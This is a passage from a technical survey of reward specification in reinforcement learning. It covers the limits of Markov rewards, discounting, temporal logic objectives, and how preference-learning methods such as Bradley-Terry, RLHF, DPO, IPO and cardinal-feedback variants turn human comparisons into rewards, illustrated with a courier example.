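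The proof needs only two states with two actions each. Suppose the courier makes two trips, each by van or by bicycle, and the designer wants it to use each vehicle once. Let v₁ and b₁ be the rewards for taking the van and the bicycle on the first trip, and v₂ and b₂ the rewards on the second.

| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Van, then bicycle | v₁ + γb₂ | Yes |
| Bicycle, then van | b₁ + γv₂ | Yes |
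| Van twice | v₁ + γv₂ | No |
| Bicycle twice | b₁ + γb₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, M, the other two returns add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too. Because the totals are equal, no rewards can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable policies are allowed to have different returns.

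That looser requirement does help with other tasks. Suppose the courier only has to use the bicycle at least once, which makes three of the four policies acceptable. If those three have equal returns, the fourth must have the same return. But a reward of 1 for each bicycle trip gives the three acceptable policies returns of 1 + γ, γ and 1, and gives "van twice" a return of 0.

The difficulty arises because the state at the start of the second trip doesn't record which vehicle the courier used on the first. If it did, a reward of 1 for switching vehicles would be Markov. So the theorem limits what rewards can express for a given description of the states. Adding memory to the state removes this limit, as in the thermostat example, but increases the number of states.

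Abel and colleagues' other example is less troubling. A designer can ask for a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, but no reward can distinguish policies that differ only in that state. This makes no difference in practice, because those policies produce the same runs.

A designer who wants one particular deterministic policy can always make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain that this isn't enough because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the rewards also need to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

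### Working out the rewards

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. For each policy, it computes the discounted number of times that the agent is expected to take each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = the sum over t of γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The policy's expected return is the sum of R(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in the rewards, so requiring one policy to do better than another gives a linear inequality. A linear program can find rewards that satisfy many such inequalities at once.

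Given a set of acceptable policies, the program finds rewards that give them all the same return and make every neighbouring policy worse by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. A neighbour is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards express the task, and if it is zero, no rewards do. (The rewards must be bounded, since otherwise doubling them would double ε.) The program can ignore the other unacceptable policies because a series of single-state improvements leads from any of them to an optimal policy, and this series must pass through a neighbour. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but only eight differ from any given policy in a single state.

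The method's running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the list that defines the task, but that list can be enormous. With 20 states and two actions, a complete ordering covers about a million policies. The method also requires that rewards can be any numbers. If they must come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether any assignment of them produces a given ordering of policies is NP-hard.

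To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A random set of policies isn't much like a task someone would want done, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often designers will meet the problem, but it does show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed cases. A reward function that works in one environment may fail in another, and sometimes no single function works in every environment, even though each has one that does.

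The numbers ρ(s, a) also give a geometric test. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) treats each policy's list of these numbers as a point in space. A single reward function and a pass mark can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when the smallest convex region around the acceptable points doesn't touch the one around the unacceptable points. In the two-trip example, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with the acceptable policies at opposite corners. The two regions are the parallelogram's diagonals, which cross, so no single reward function and pass mark can separate the policies.

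Several reward functions, each with its own pass mark, can specify more tasks than a single reward function can. For example, one could count van trips and another bicycle trips, with a pass mark of one for each (ignoring discounting). Of the four deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones pass. But a courier that tosses a coin before each trip also averages one trip by van and one by bicycle, so it passes even though it uses the same vehicle twice half the time.

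### The conditions for a Markov reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. If preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the designer can set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility at that step. These rewards add up to the history's utility, but each may depend on the whole history so far.

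For the reward to depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible continuations, and let tA be the history in which t comes first and A follows. The axiom requires that

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

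u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the rule for adding up discounted rewards. Conversely, any utility that follows this rule satisfies the axiom. The discount factor can differ from step to step, and a factor of 0 cuts off everything that comes later.

The two-vehicle task violates the axiom because continuing by bicycle is better than continuing by van after a van trip, but worse after a bicycle trip. Multiplying a difference by γ(t) can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it.

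The reward hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that satisfy all five axioms. A designer can often fix a violation of the fifth axiom by adding memory to the state, but this does not help with goals that violate continuity or independence, such as an absolute priority or a cap on the average risk.

Skalse and Abate prove results about three types of goal that designers might have. In the first, the agent has several reward functions and a rule for combining their expected returns. They show that a single reward function can reproduce the resulting order of policies only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does so. This resembles Harsanyi's theorem about groups. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward function therefore cannot express the goals of putting one reward strictly before another, maximising the lowest expected return, or maximising one reward while keeping another above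 a minimum.

Their second result concerns attitudes to risk. If two reward functions share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and put all conceivable infinite runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive affine transformation. A designer therefore can't make an agent risk-averse by choosing rewards whose return is, say, the square root of the original return. If each delivery originally adds 1 to the return, without discounting, then under the square root the first adds 1 but the second adds only 0.41, so the reward for a delivery would have to depend on how many came before.

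The same theorem narrows the gap between ordinal and cardinal specifications. A ranking of the courier's four outcomes does not determine how much better each outcome is than the next. But when utility is a discounted sum of rewards, a ranking of all conceivable runs does determine this, because it shows how much reward at one step makes up for a loss at another. Skalse and Abate point out that this may not hold if the environment makes many runs impossible. On a single journey with a reward only at the end, for example, the designer can still give the four outcomes any utilities that fit the ranking.

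The third type of goal, such as "always be able to return to the depot", concerns what the agent could do. A designer who knows the map can find the states with no way back and penalize them. But those states change with the road layout, so no single reward function expresses the instruction in every environment.

### Discounting a pass-or-fail goal

The simplest way to turn a success predicate into rewards is to give 1 on success and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of success. With a discount factor of 0.9, success at step n is worth only 0.9ⁿ, and the courier may prefer a faster but less reliable plan.

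| Plan | Probability of success | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver at step 10 | 1 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 |
| Deliver at step 3 or fail | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.365 |

The courier gives up half its chance of success to finish seven steps earlier. It would choose the certain plan if the discount factor were above about 0.906. As *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains, the reward function and the discount factor together determine how an agent orders runs, so a designer who changes the discount factor to speed up learning may also change the task.

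Discounting has the opposite effect when the goal is to avoid something, because it gives distant failures little weight. If trespassing carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, certain trespass at step 30 has an expected discounted penalty of 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042. A 0.05 chance of trespass at step 1 has a larger one, 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the courier prefers the plan that is certain to fail.

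The discounted goal can still be interpreted as binary if we suppose that the customer cancels the order with probability 0.1 before each step. The order then remains open at step n with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the discounted value of a plan is its probability of delivering before a cancellation. If customers do cancel at that rate, the courier is right to hurry. Otherwise, the designer has made it plan for a cancellation risk that differs from the real one.

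In a finite environment, the discounted agent maximises its probability of success if γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the environment. If one plan succeeds with probability 1 and another succeeds with probability 0.99 but takes 100 fewer steps, γ has to exceed about 0.9999 for the agent to prefer the first.

### When failure cannot be excluded

Removing the discount altogether can leave an agent with no reason to finish. A courier that can deliver tomorrow as reliably as today loses nothing by waiting, and if it reasons this way every day, it never delivers.

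Planners often give each step a cost and ask for the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost. This works if some policy is certain to reach the goal. If every policy might leave the agent stuck forever, with costs still accumulating, they all have infinite expected cost and can't be ranked by it.

Andrey Kolobov, Mausam and Daniel Weld examined this problem in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012). One solution is to give failure a finite penalty. Another is to maximise the probability of success first and use cost only to choose among the policies that achieve the maximum. Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch's *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (2012) follows the second approach and averages the cost over successful runs only.

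Suppose the courier has three policies. The first succeeds with probability 0.95 at an average cost of 20, the second with probability 0.95 at a cost of 12, and the third with probability 0.94 at a cost of 2. If the courier compares policies by probability of success and uses cost only to break ties, it picks the second, and it would do so even if the third cost nothing. Suppose instead that each failure carries a penalty D and no other cost. The second policy then has an expected cost of 0.95 × 12 + 0.05D and the third has 0.94 × 2 + 0.06D, so the courier picks the second only when D is above 952. In any finite environment, some penalty is large enough to select a policy with the highest probability of success, but the designer can't know how large it has to be without knowing the environment.

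An absolute priority for success violates continuity, like the lexicographic rankings in earlier sections. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop that axiom and represent the reward at each step by a list of numbers in order of priority. They identify a condition under which preferences need two numbers instead of one. They also show that the best policies in this setting keep many useful properties that they have with ordinary rewards. Policies lose these properties when the agent instead has to maximise one reward subject to limits on others.

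### Temporal logic

A designer can use linear temporal logic to write a success predicate for whole runs. The logic starts with labels on states. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for example, defines a Markov decision process to include a function that lists the basic propositions true in each state, such as "at the customer's door". Formulas combine these propositions with "and", "or", "not" and four operators about time: next (○), always (□), eventually (◇) and until (U).

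| Formula | Runs that pass |
|---|---|
| ◇customer | The courier reaches the customer at some point |
| □¬site | The courier never enters the construction site |
| ¬site U customer | The courier reaches the customer and stays out of the site until then |
| □(order → ◇customer) | After every order, the courier reaches the customer |

The first formula specifies an achievement task and the second a maintenance task. The language can also express the two-vehicle task that Markov rewards cannot express. If the label records which vehicle is in use, the formula is (van ∧ ○bicycle) ∨ (bicycle ∧ ○van).

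A program acts on a formula by first translating it into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels and stores whatever matters for the rest of the run. For the two-vehicle task, the automaton only has to store the first vehicle. The program then plans with states that combine the environment's state and the automaton's. As before, this adds memory to the state, but only the memory that the formula requires. The automaton can still be very large for a long formula.

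In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including temporal logic and Markov rewards. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determine whether the first can produce every ordering of policies that the second can. They consider only policies that depend on the current state, and they rank policies under a temporal formula by the probability that a run satisfies it.

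Neither temporal logic nor Markov rewards can replace the other. In an environment without chance, a reward function can rank three deterministic policies in strict order, but a formula can't, because each policy either satisfies it or doesn't. Formulas, however, can express sharp distinctions that rewards can't. Suppose a courier must never trespass, and one patrol route has no risk of trespassing while another has a one-in-a-million risk each day. If the patrol goes on forever, the probability of never trespassing is 1 on the first route and 0 on the second. Expected discounted reward can't jump like this, because it changes gradually as the probabilities change.

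Subramani and colleagues also include objectives that apply a further function to the expected return, for example to treat every policy with at least a 0.5 chance of success as equally good. No formula or Markov reward can express this kind of satisficing in general. The researchers suspect that the most expressive of the 17 approaches are too hard to optimise, but leave that question to future work.

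### Limits on learning from formulas

The sharp distinctions that formulas can make are a problem for an agent that must learn about its environment by trial and error. Suppose the agent watches both patrol routes for 1,000 days. With probability 0.999, it sees no trespass on the risky route, so it can't tell the two apart, yet choosing the risky route reduces its probability of success from 1 to 0. Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem in general, because the daily risk could be even smaller.

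Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin prove a general version of this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). For some formulas, a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of steps that depends only on the size of the environment and the accuracy required. These are exactly the formulas whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. Formulas with "eventually" or "always" generally aren't among them, because a run that hasn't yet reached the customer may still do so, and one that has avoided the site so far may still enter it.

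A deadline makes the task learnable. If the courier only has to avoid trespassing for 1,000 days, the risky route succeeds with probability 0.999, so choosing it by mistake barely lowers the chance of success. Knowing more about the environment also helps. If the designer knows that the daily risk on a route is either zero or at least 1 in 1,000, about 7,000 days without a trespass are enough to rule out the risky case with a 0.001 chance of error. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so an agent may still learn such tasks in many particular environments.

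### Scoring how well a run meets a formula

An ordinary temporal logic formula, like other success predicates, treats a near miss as a complete failure. In *Formally Reasoning about Quality* (2016), Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman extend temporal logic so that each run gets a score from 0 to 1. "And" can take the lower of two scores and "or" the higher, and the designer can add other functions, such as weighted averages. For example, a formula that gives a weight of 0.75 to reaching the customer and 0.25 to avoiding toll roads scores 0.75 for a run that delivers but pays a toll. Such a formula has only finitely many possible scores, so a program can turn "the score is at least 0.75" into a pass-or-fail test and use the usual methods.

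*Discounting in LTL* (2014) lets the score fall with delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a run that first reaches the customer at step 10 scores 0.349 for "eventually", the same as under the discounted reward.

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, expresses conditions on quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed. Later researchers added a robustness score that measures the margin by which a run passes or fails. The score for "the distance is at least 5 metres" is the distance minus 5. "Not" changes the sign, "and" and "always" take the lowest score, and "or" and "eventually" take the highest. If the courier's distances from the site are 12, 7 and 9 metres, the scores are 7, 2 and 4, so "always at least 5 metres away" scores 2. A run passes if its score is positive and fails if it is negative.

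These scores help a program improve a run that fails, since they show whether a change brings it closer to passing. But they also add comparisons that the original formula didn't contain. Suppose the courier must also arrive by a deadline. One run passes with 2 metres and 5 minutes to spare, and another with 3 metres and 1 minute. The lowest margins are 2 and 1, so the first run scores higher. If the program measures distance in kilometres, the lowest margins are 0.002 and 0.003, so the second run scores higher. The designer has to decide how many metres are worth a minute, as with any cardinal specification.

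An agent that maximises its average robustness may also succeed less often. A policy that scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise averages 0.8. Another that scores 4 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise averages 2, but fails four times as often.

### Ranked rewards

The designer might be able to rank the possible results of each step, such as a good, fair or bad delivery, without giving them numbers. That ranking doesn't determine which whole runs are better, even when the results are certain. A run with one good delivery and one bad one is better than a run with two fair ones if good, fair and bad are worth 10, 2 and 1, but worse if they are worth 10, 9 and 1.

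Paul Weng's *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (2011) addresses this problem with a reference point, which plays the same role for whole runs as the benchmark lottery did for single choices. For example, the designer could score each grade by the share of deliveries on a typical round that it equals or beats. If a typical round has two good deliveries, six fair and two bad, the scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.2, so two fair deliveries beat a good and a bad one by 1.6 to 1.2. If it has six good, two fair and two bad, a fair delivery scores only 0.4, and two fair deliveries lose by 0.8 to 1.2. The agent can use dynamic programming to maximise the sum of these scores.

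The designer can avoid numbers by ranking the final results of whole runs and having the agent maximise a quantile. But as the depot example showed, a median taken partway through a journey can differ from the median for the whole journey, so the best plan may require actions that look wrong once the agent reaches them. Suppose the courier's van breaks down with probability 0.4, in which case the parcel is lost. Otherwise, the courier reaches a junction. By the main road the parcel will certainly arrive late, while by a short cut it will arrive on time with probability 0.6 and otherwise be lost.

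| Choice at the junction | Median result, judged at the junction | Median result, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | Late | Late |
| Short cut | On time | Lost |

The short cut delivers the parcel with an overall probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the courier should plan to take the main road. But if it compares medians again at the junction, it takes the short cut. This violates dynamic programming's assumption that the best continuation from a state is also part of the best overall plan.

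The courier could keep its plan by adjusting the quantile as it goes. Using the median means ignoring a 0.5 chance of failure, and the courier had a 0.4 chance of failing before the junction, which leaves 0.1. It reaches the junction with probability 0.6, so it should use the 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17-quantile there, and by that standard the main road is better. The state then has to include the current quantile as well as the courier's position.

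Another method replaces the quantile with a series of binary tasks. A policy's median is at least as good as a given level exactly when its probability of falling short of that level is below 0.5. For each level, the agent can use dynamic programming to find the highest probability of reaching it. In the example, the highest probability of arriving on time is 0.36, which is too low, and the highest probability of arriving at all is 0.6, which is enough. The best median is therefore a late delivery. The agent achieves it by taking the main road, which maximises the probability of arriving.

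## Turning comparisons into numerical rewards

A designer who has only a ranking can use a reference point to assign numerical rewards, as Weng does. Developers of language models usually infer the rewards from people's choices instead. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that people often find comparing responses far easier than giving calibrated scores.

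RLHF fits a reward model, which gives each response a number, to many such choices. It then maximises the language model's average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its probabilities have moved. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving y, and r(y) is the reward. The size of a reward difference therefore matters as well as its sign. If the original model gives two responses equally often and τ is 1, a difference of 1 makes the better response 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 5 makes it 148 times as likely. A single choice between the two responses doesn't tell the developer which difference is right.

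### The Bradley-Terry model

Most developers get the numbers from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. One way to derive it is to assume that a labeller's impression of each response is the true reward plus a random error, and that the labeller picks the response that makes the better impression. If the reward of y is higher than that of y′ by d, the labeller picks y unless the errors favour y′ by more than d. When the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than a normal curve, this gives

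P(y chosen over y′) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The labeller picks y half the time when d = 0 and about 73 per cent of the time when d = 1, since 1/(1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73. If p is the probability that the labeller picks y, then d = ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

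These differences depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. The table compares the logistic distribution with two alternatives, scaled so that a 73.1 per cent share corresponds to a difference of 1 under all three.

| Share choosing the better response | Logistic | Normal | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
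| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 2.2 or more |

A developer can partly check the assumption with a third response. If A beats B 73.1 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 88 per cent of the time with logistic errors, 89 per cent with normal errors and 96 per cent with uniform ones. Data could easily rule out the uniform distribution, but it would take many comparisons to distinguish the other two, whose predictions differ most for nearly unanimous choices.

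Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that labellers who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the returns, while labellers whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula also reveal the differences, because they make more mistakes when two runs are close in value. The researchers warn that learning the differences this way relies heavily on the precise form of the errors and on unlimited data.

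### Unanimous choices

If every labeller prefers y to y′, no finite reward difference fits best, because a larger one always makes the observed choices more probable. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF. DPO reverses the formula for the best policy, treating τ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the reward of y, where π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving y. It can therefore fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. When the reward difference is infinite, the trained model never gives y′, however large τ is, so the penalty for moving away from the original model has no effect.

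Small samples often look unanimous. If 80 per cent of people prefer y, three labellers will all choose it with probability 0.51, and a single labeller always produces a "unanimous" result. In one of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' tests, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three responses. For every value of τ they tried, DPO put all its probability on the response that won both its comparisons. RLHF is less affected in practice because developers stop the reward model from fitting the data too closely. The size of a reward difference then partly reflects how strongly they limited the fit.

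### What a good fit means

The Bradley-Terry model can fit the data perfectly even when its rewards are poor measures of value. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it always fits if the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. Suppose a developer automatically marks every response from a strong model as better than every response from a weak one. If the strong model gives a certain response 20 per cent of the time and the weak model 5 per cent, its reward is ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 1.39. This reward measures how much more often the strong model gives the response than the weak one does, which may differ from how useful the response is.

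When no set of rewards fits the comparisons exactly, training finds the closest match and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. The developer's choice of comparisons can therefore change the rewards even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If all three pairs appear equally often, the three responses get equal rewards. If the developer never compares A with C, the fitted model predicts that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, although the true figure is a third.

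### A medical error and a spelling mistake

Training may improve a language model's answers to some prompts and worsen its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't contain enough information to settle such trade-offs. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on two others. B wins two comparisons out of three. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, A is far better overall.

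By the theorem, no training method that uses only these comparisons can select the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. To prove it, suppose only two models are available and they differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. Suppose also that two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and so prefers model 2. They would label every comparison identically, so any method would give them both the same model, which would be the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

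The proof depends on a trade-off between the two prompts. If a third model gave the better response to both, both developers would want it, and comparisons would be enough to identify it. Real training seems to involve trade-offs, since a model has limited capacity and has to stay close to the original. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during DPO training, the average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

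The proof also assumes that labels always match the developer's preference. If labellers made more mistakes on less important differences, choice frequencies would distinguish the two developers. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Frequencies reflect how easily people can tell which response is better, even when the difference is trivial. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, so there are no frequencies to measure.

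### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Training then minimises the squared gap between each stated amount and the difference in reward between the two responses. With enough accurate data, this selects the most preferred available model, provided that a dollar is worth the same to the labeller in every case.

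Five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made over 25,000 judgements on responses from two public datasets. For some judgements, they used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of money. The labellers reported that giving an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. One of them gave 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, and 0.13 for a slightly more informative definition of "nuclear family".

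To see whether the amounts were more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with DPO and another with CDPO, their version of DPO for stated amounts. CDPO predicted the amounts in held-out data with a mean squared error 55.92 per cent lower than DPO's. The labels therefore contain a learnable pattern that the Bradley-Terry fit misses. But CDPO was trained and tested on the same kind of number, so the result doesn't show that the amounts match what people really value. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because they don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic errors for each pair, while the spread of amounts across pairs depends on which pairs the researchers chose.

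A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole model they preferred. CDPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, against 83.3 per cent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods favoured different models, the rates were 91.7 per cent for CDPO and 33.3 per cent for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

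They also trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on simulated preferences from an existing reward model. CDPO produced a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The two methods' results were closer with the human labels, which, unlike the simulated ones, are not exact.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
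| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Gives the preferred response when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Gives the preferred response when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| MMLU | 56.7% | 56.4% |
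| AGIEval | 30.5% | 30.6% |

CDPO gives the preferred response about as often as DPO, but does better on the comparisons that matter more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, it wins 55 per cent more often, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error. Three other tests, of truthfulness, knowledge and reasoning, show almost no difference. The results depend on how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. With a much weaker constraint, CDPO gives the preferred response 65 per cent of the time and DPO 50 per cent, while with a stronger one the figure is only 34 per cent for both.

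### Comparisons that reveal degrees

The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it is narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle that alignment needs cardinal feedback. Comparisons between whole models are also ordinal, and enough of them would solve the problem. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if a developer's ranking of all possible models satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, it determines the rewards except for one common factor and a constant for each prompt, neither of which affects which model is best.

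This works because a language model is a collection of lotteries, one for each prompt. Suppose one model always corrects the spelling mistake but never the medical error, while another never corrects the spelling mistake but corrects the medical error with probability p. If the spelling correction is worth 0.2 and the medical correction is worth 100, the labeller is indifferent between the models when p is 0.002. Choices between such models would reveal that the medical correction is worth 500 times as much, without anyone having to put a number on either correction.

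Gambles on the responses to a single prompt show how large one improvement is compared with another on that prompt, but each prompt still has its own unit. The two developers in the proof could agree on all such gambles and still disagree about which prompt matters more, so the gambles have to involve both prompts.

These choices are hard for the same reason that it is hard to elicit a large penalty with a single gamble. Comparing whole models is also slow. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two leading models. They list choices between lotteries as future work.

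### Objections to amounts of money

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers never paid the amounts they stated. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of how much people value AI-written text, describes the gap between stated and actual willingness to pay as well documented and uses an auction to avoid it. Participants bid up to $15 for a text, and a random draw sets the price. Anyone who bids more than the price buys the text at that price. An honest bid is best because someone who values a text at $3 could have to pay $4 if they bid $5, or miss the chance to buy it for $2.50 if they bid $2.

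Whitfill and Slocum reply that real payments are hard to arrange for language models, and they cite a 2005 meta-analysis that they read as finding no major difference between hypothetical and real amounts. Doubling every amount would also do no harm, since only the ratios matter. But labellers would distort training if they exaggerated some improvements more than others, for example by naming huge sums for safety because they didn't have to pay.

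The same practical problem arose in *PRISM-X* (2026), which collected bids on whole models. Participants used sliders to bid between $0 and $10 for a week's subscription to each model, under rules that reward honest bids. The 8,460 bids averaged $2.96. The researchers told participants afterwards that they could not supply the subscriptions. Bidding on whole models avoids having to weigh one prompt against another, but a developer has to build the models first.

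Another objection is that five people are too few and don't agree well. Whitfill and Slocum measured about 67 per cent agreement on a small shared set. They reply that their theory concerns only the developer's preference, so they are not trying to combine different people's views. That answers the theoretical objection, but a developer who hires labellers still needs them to share its priorities.

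A rich labeller might give $20 where a poor one who cares just as much gives $2, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. The combined distribution then has a single peak and few extreme values, which they take as a sign that the scales match. But the division also removes any real difference in how much the labellers care or how important their prompts were, as does putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

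Even for one person, equal differences in money may not reflect equal differences in value if their utility of money is curved, as in Bernoulli's formula. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) notes that this curvature can reverse comparisons based on money, especially when the amounts are small. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats choices and valuations as two noisy measures of the same preference, and warns that simple comparisons of choice proportions may mislead.

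Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" give developers some information about the strength of a preference without asking for amounts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving these labels arbitrary numerical weights. It uses ordinal regression, which places the labels in order along a scale of reward differences and learns the boundaries between them from the data. The method predicts held-out labels to within one level about 85 per cent of the time. Such labels can distinguish the medical correction from the spelling correction only if the labeller puts them at different levels. The distances between levels also still depend on an assumed distribution of errors.

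### Counting wins

A developer can also train the model to win comparisons without inferring reward differences. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, maximises the probability that a labeller prefers the model's response to one from a fixed policy, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Raising this probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds ten times as much to this objective, before the penalty, as raising it from 0.98 to 0.99. The Bradley-Terry reward difference, however, increases by 0.41 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

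Because a probability can't exceed 1, unanimous choices no longer overwhelm the penalty. Suppose the original model gives responses y and y′ equally often, and everyone prefers y. Whatever the value of τ, DPO ends up giving y every time. IPO gives it 62 per cent of the time when τ is 1, and 99.3 per cent when τ is 0.1.

In another test, with four responses, the fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75. The first beats the second with probability 0.99 but usually loses to the other two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that with τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 probability. But if all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average share of wins, which is 0.75 for the fourth and 0.50 for the first. The model alone therefore can't explain DPO's choice, which must have also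 depended on how the researchers sampled the comparisons or ran the training.

IPO trains the model to increase the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by a fixed factor, e^(1/(2τ)), relative to the original model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this factor may be too small to correct the original model's ranking. With τ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.7. If the original model gives the worse response ten times as often as the better one, a model that meets IPO's target exactly still gives it about 3.7 times as often.

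IPO's score also implies how much better one response is than another. The score is the probability of beating a benchmark, so the distance between two responses depends on the benchmark, as it did for the courier's routes. If errors were uniform and no difference were large enough to make a choice certain, the score would measure reward differences exactly. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies to IPO as well, since IPO learns from the same comparisons as DPO, in which correcting a spelling mistake and correcting a medical error each count as one win.

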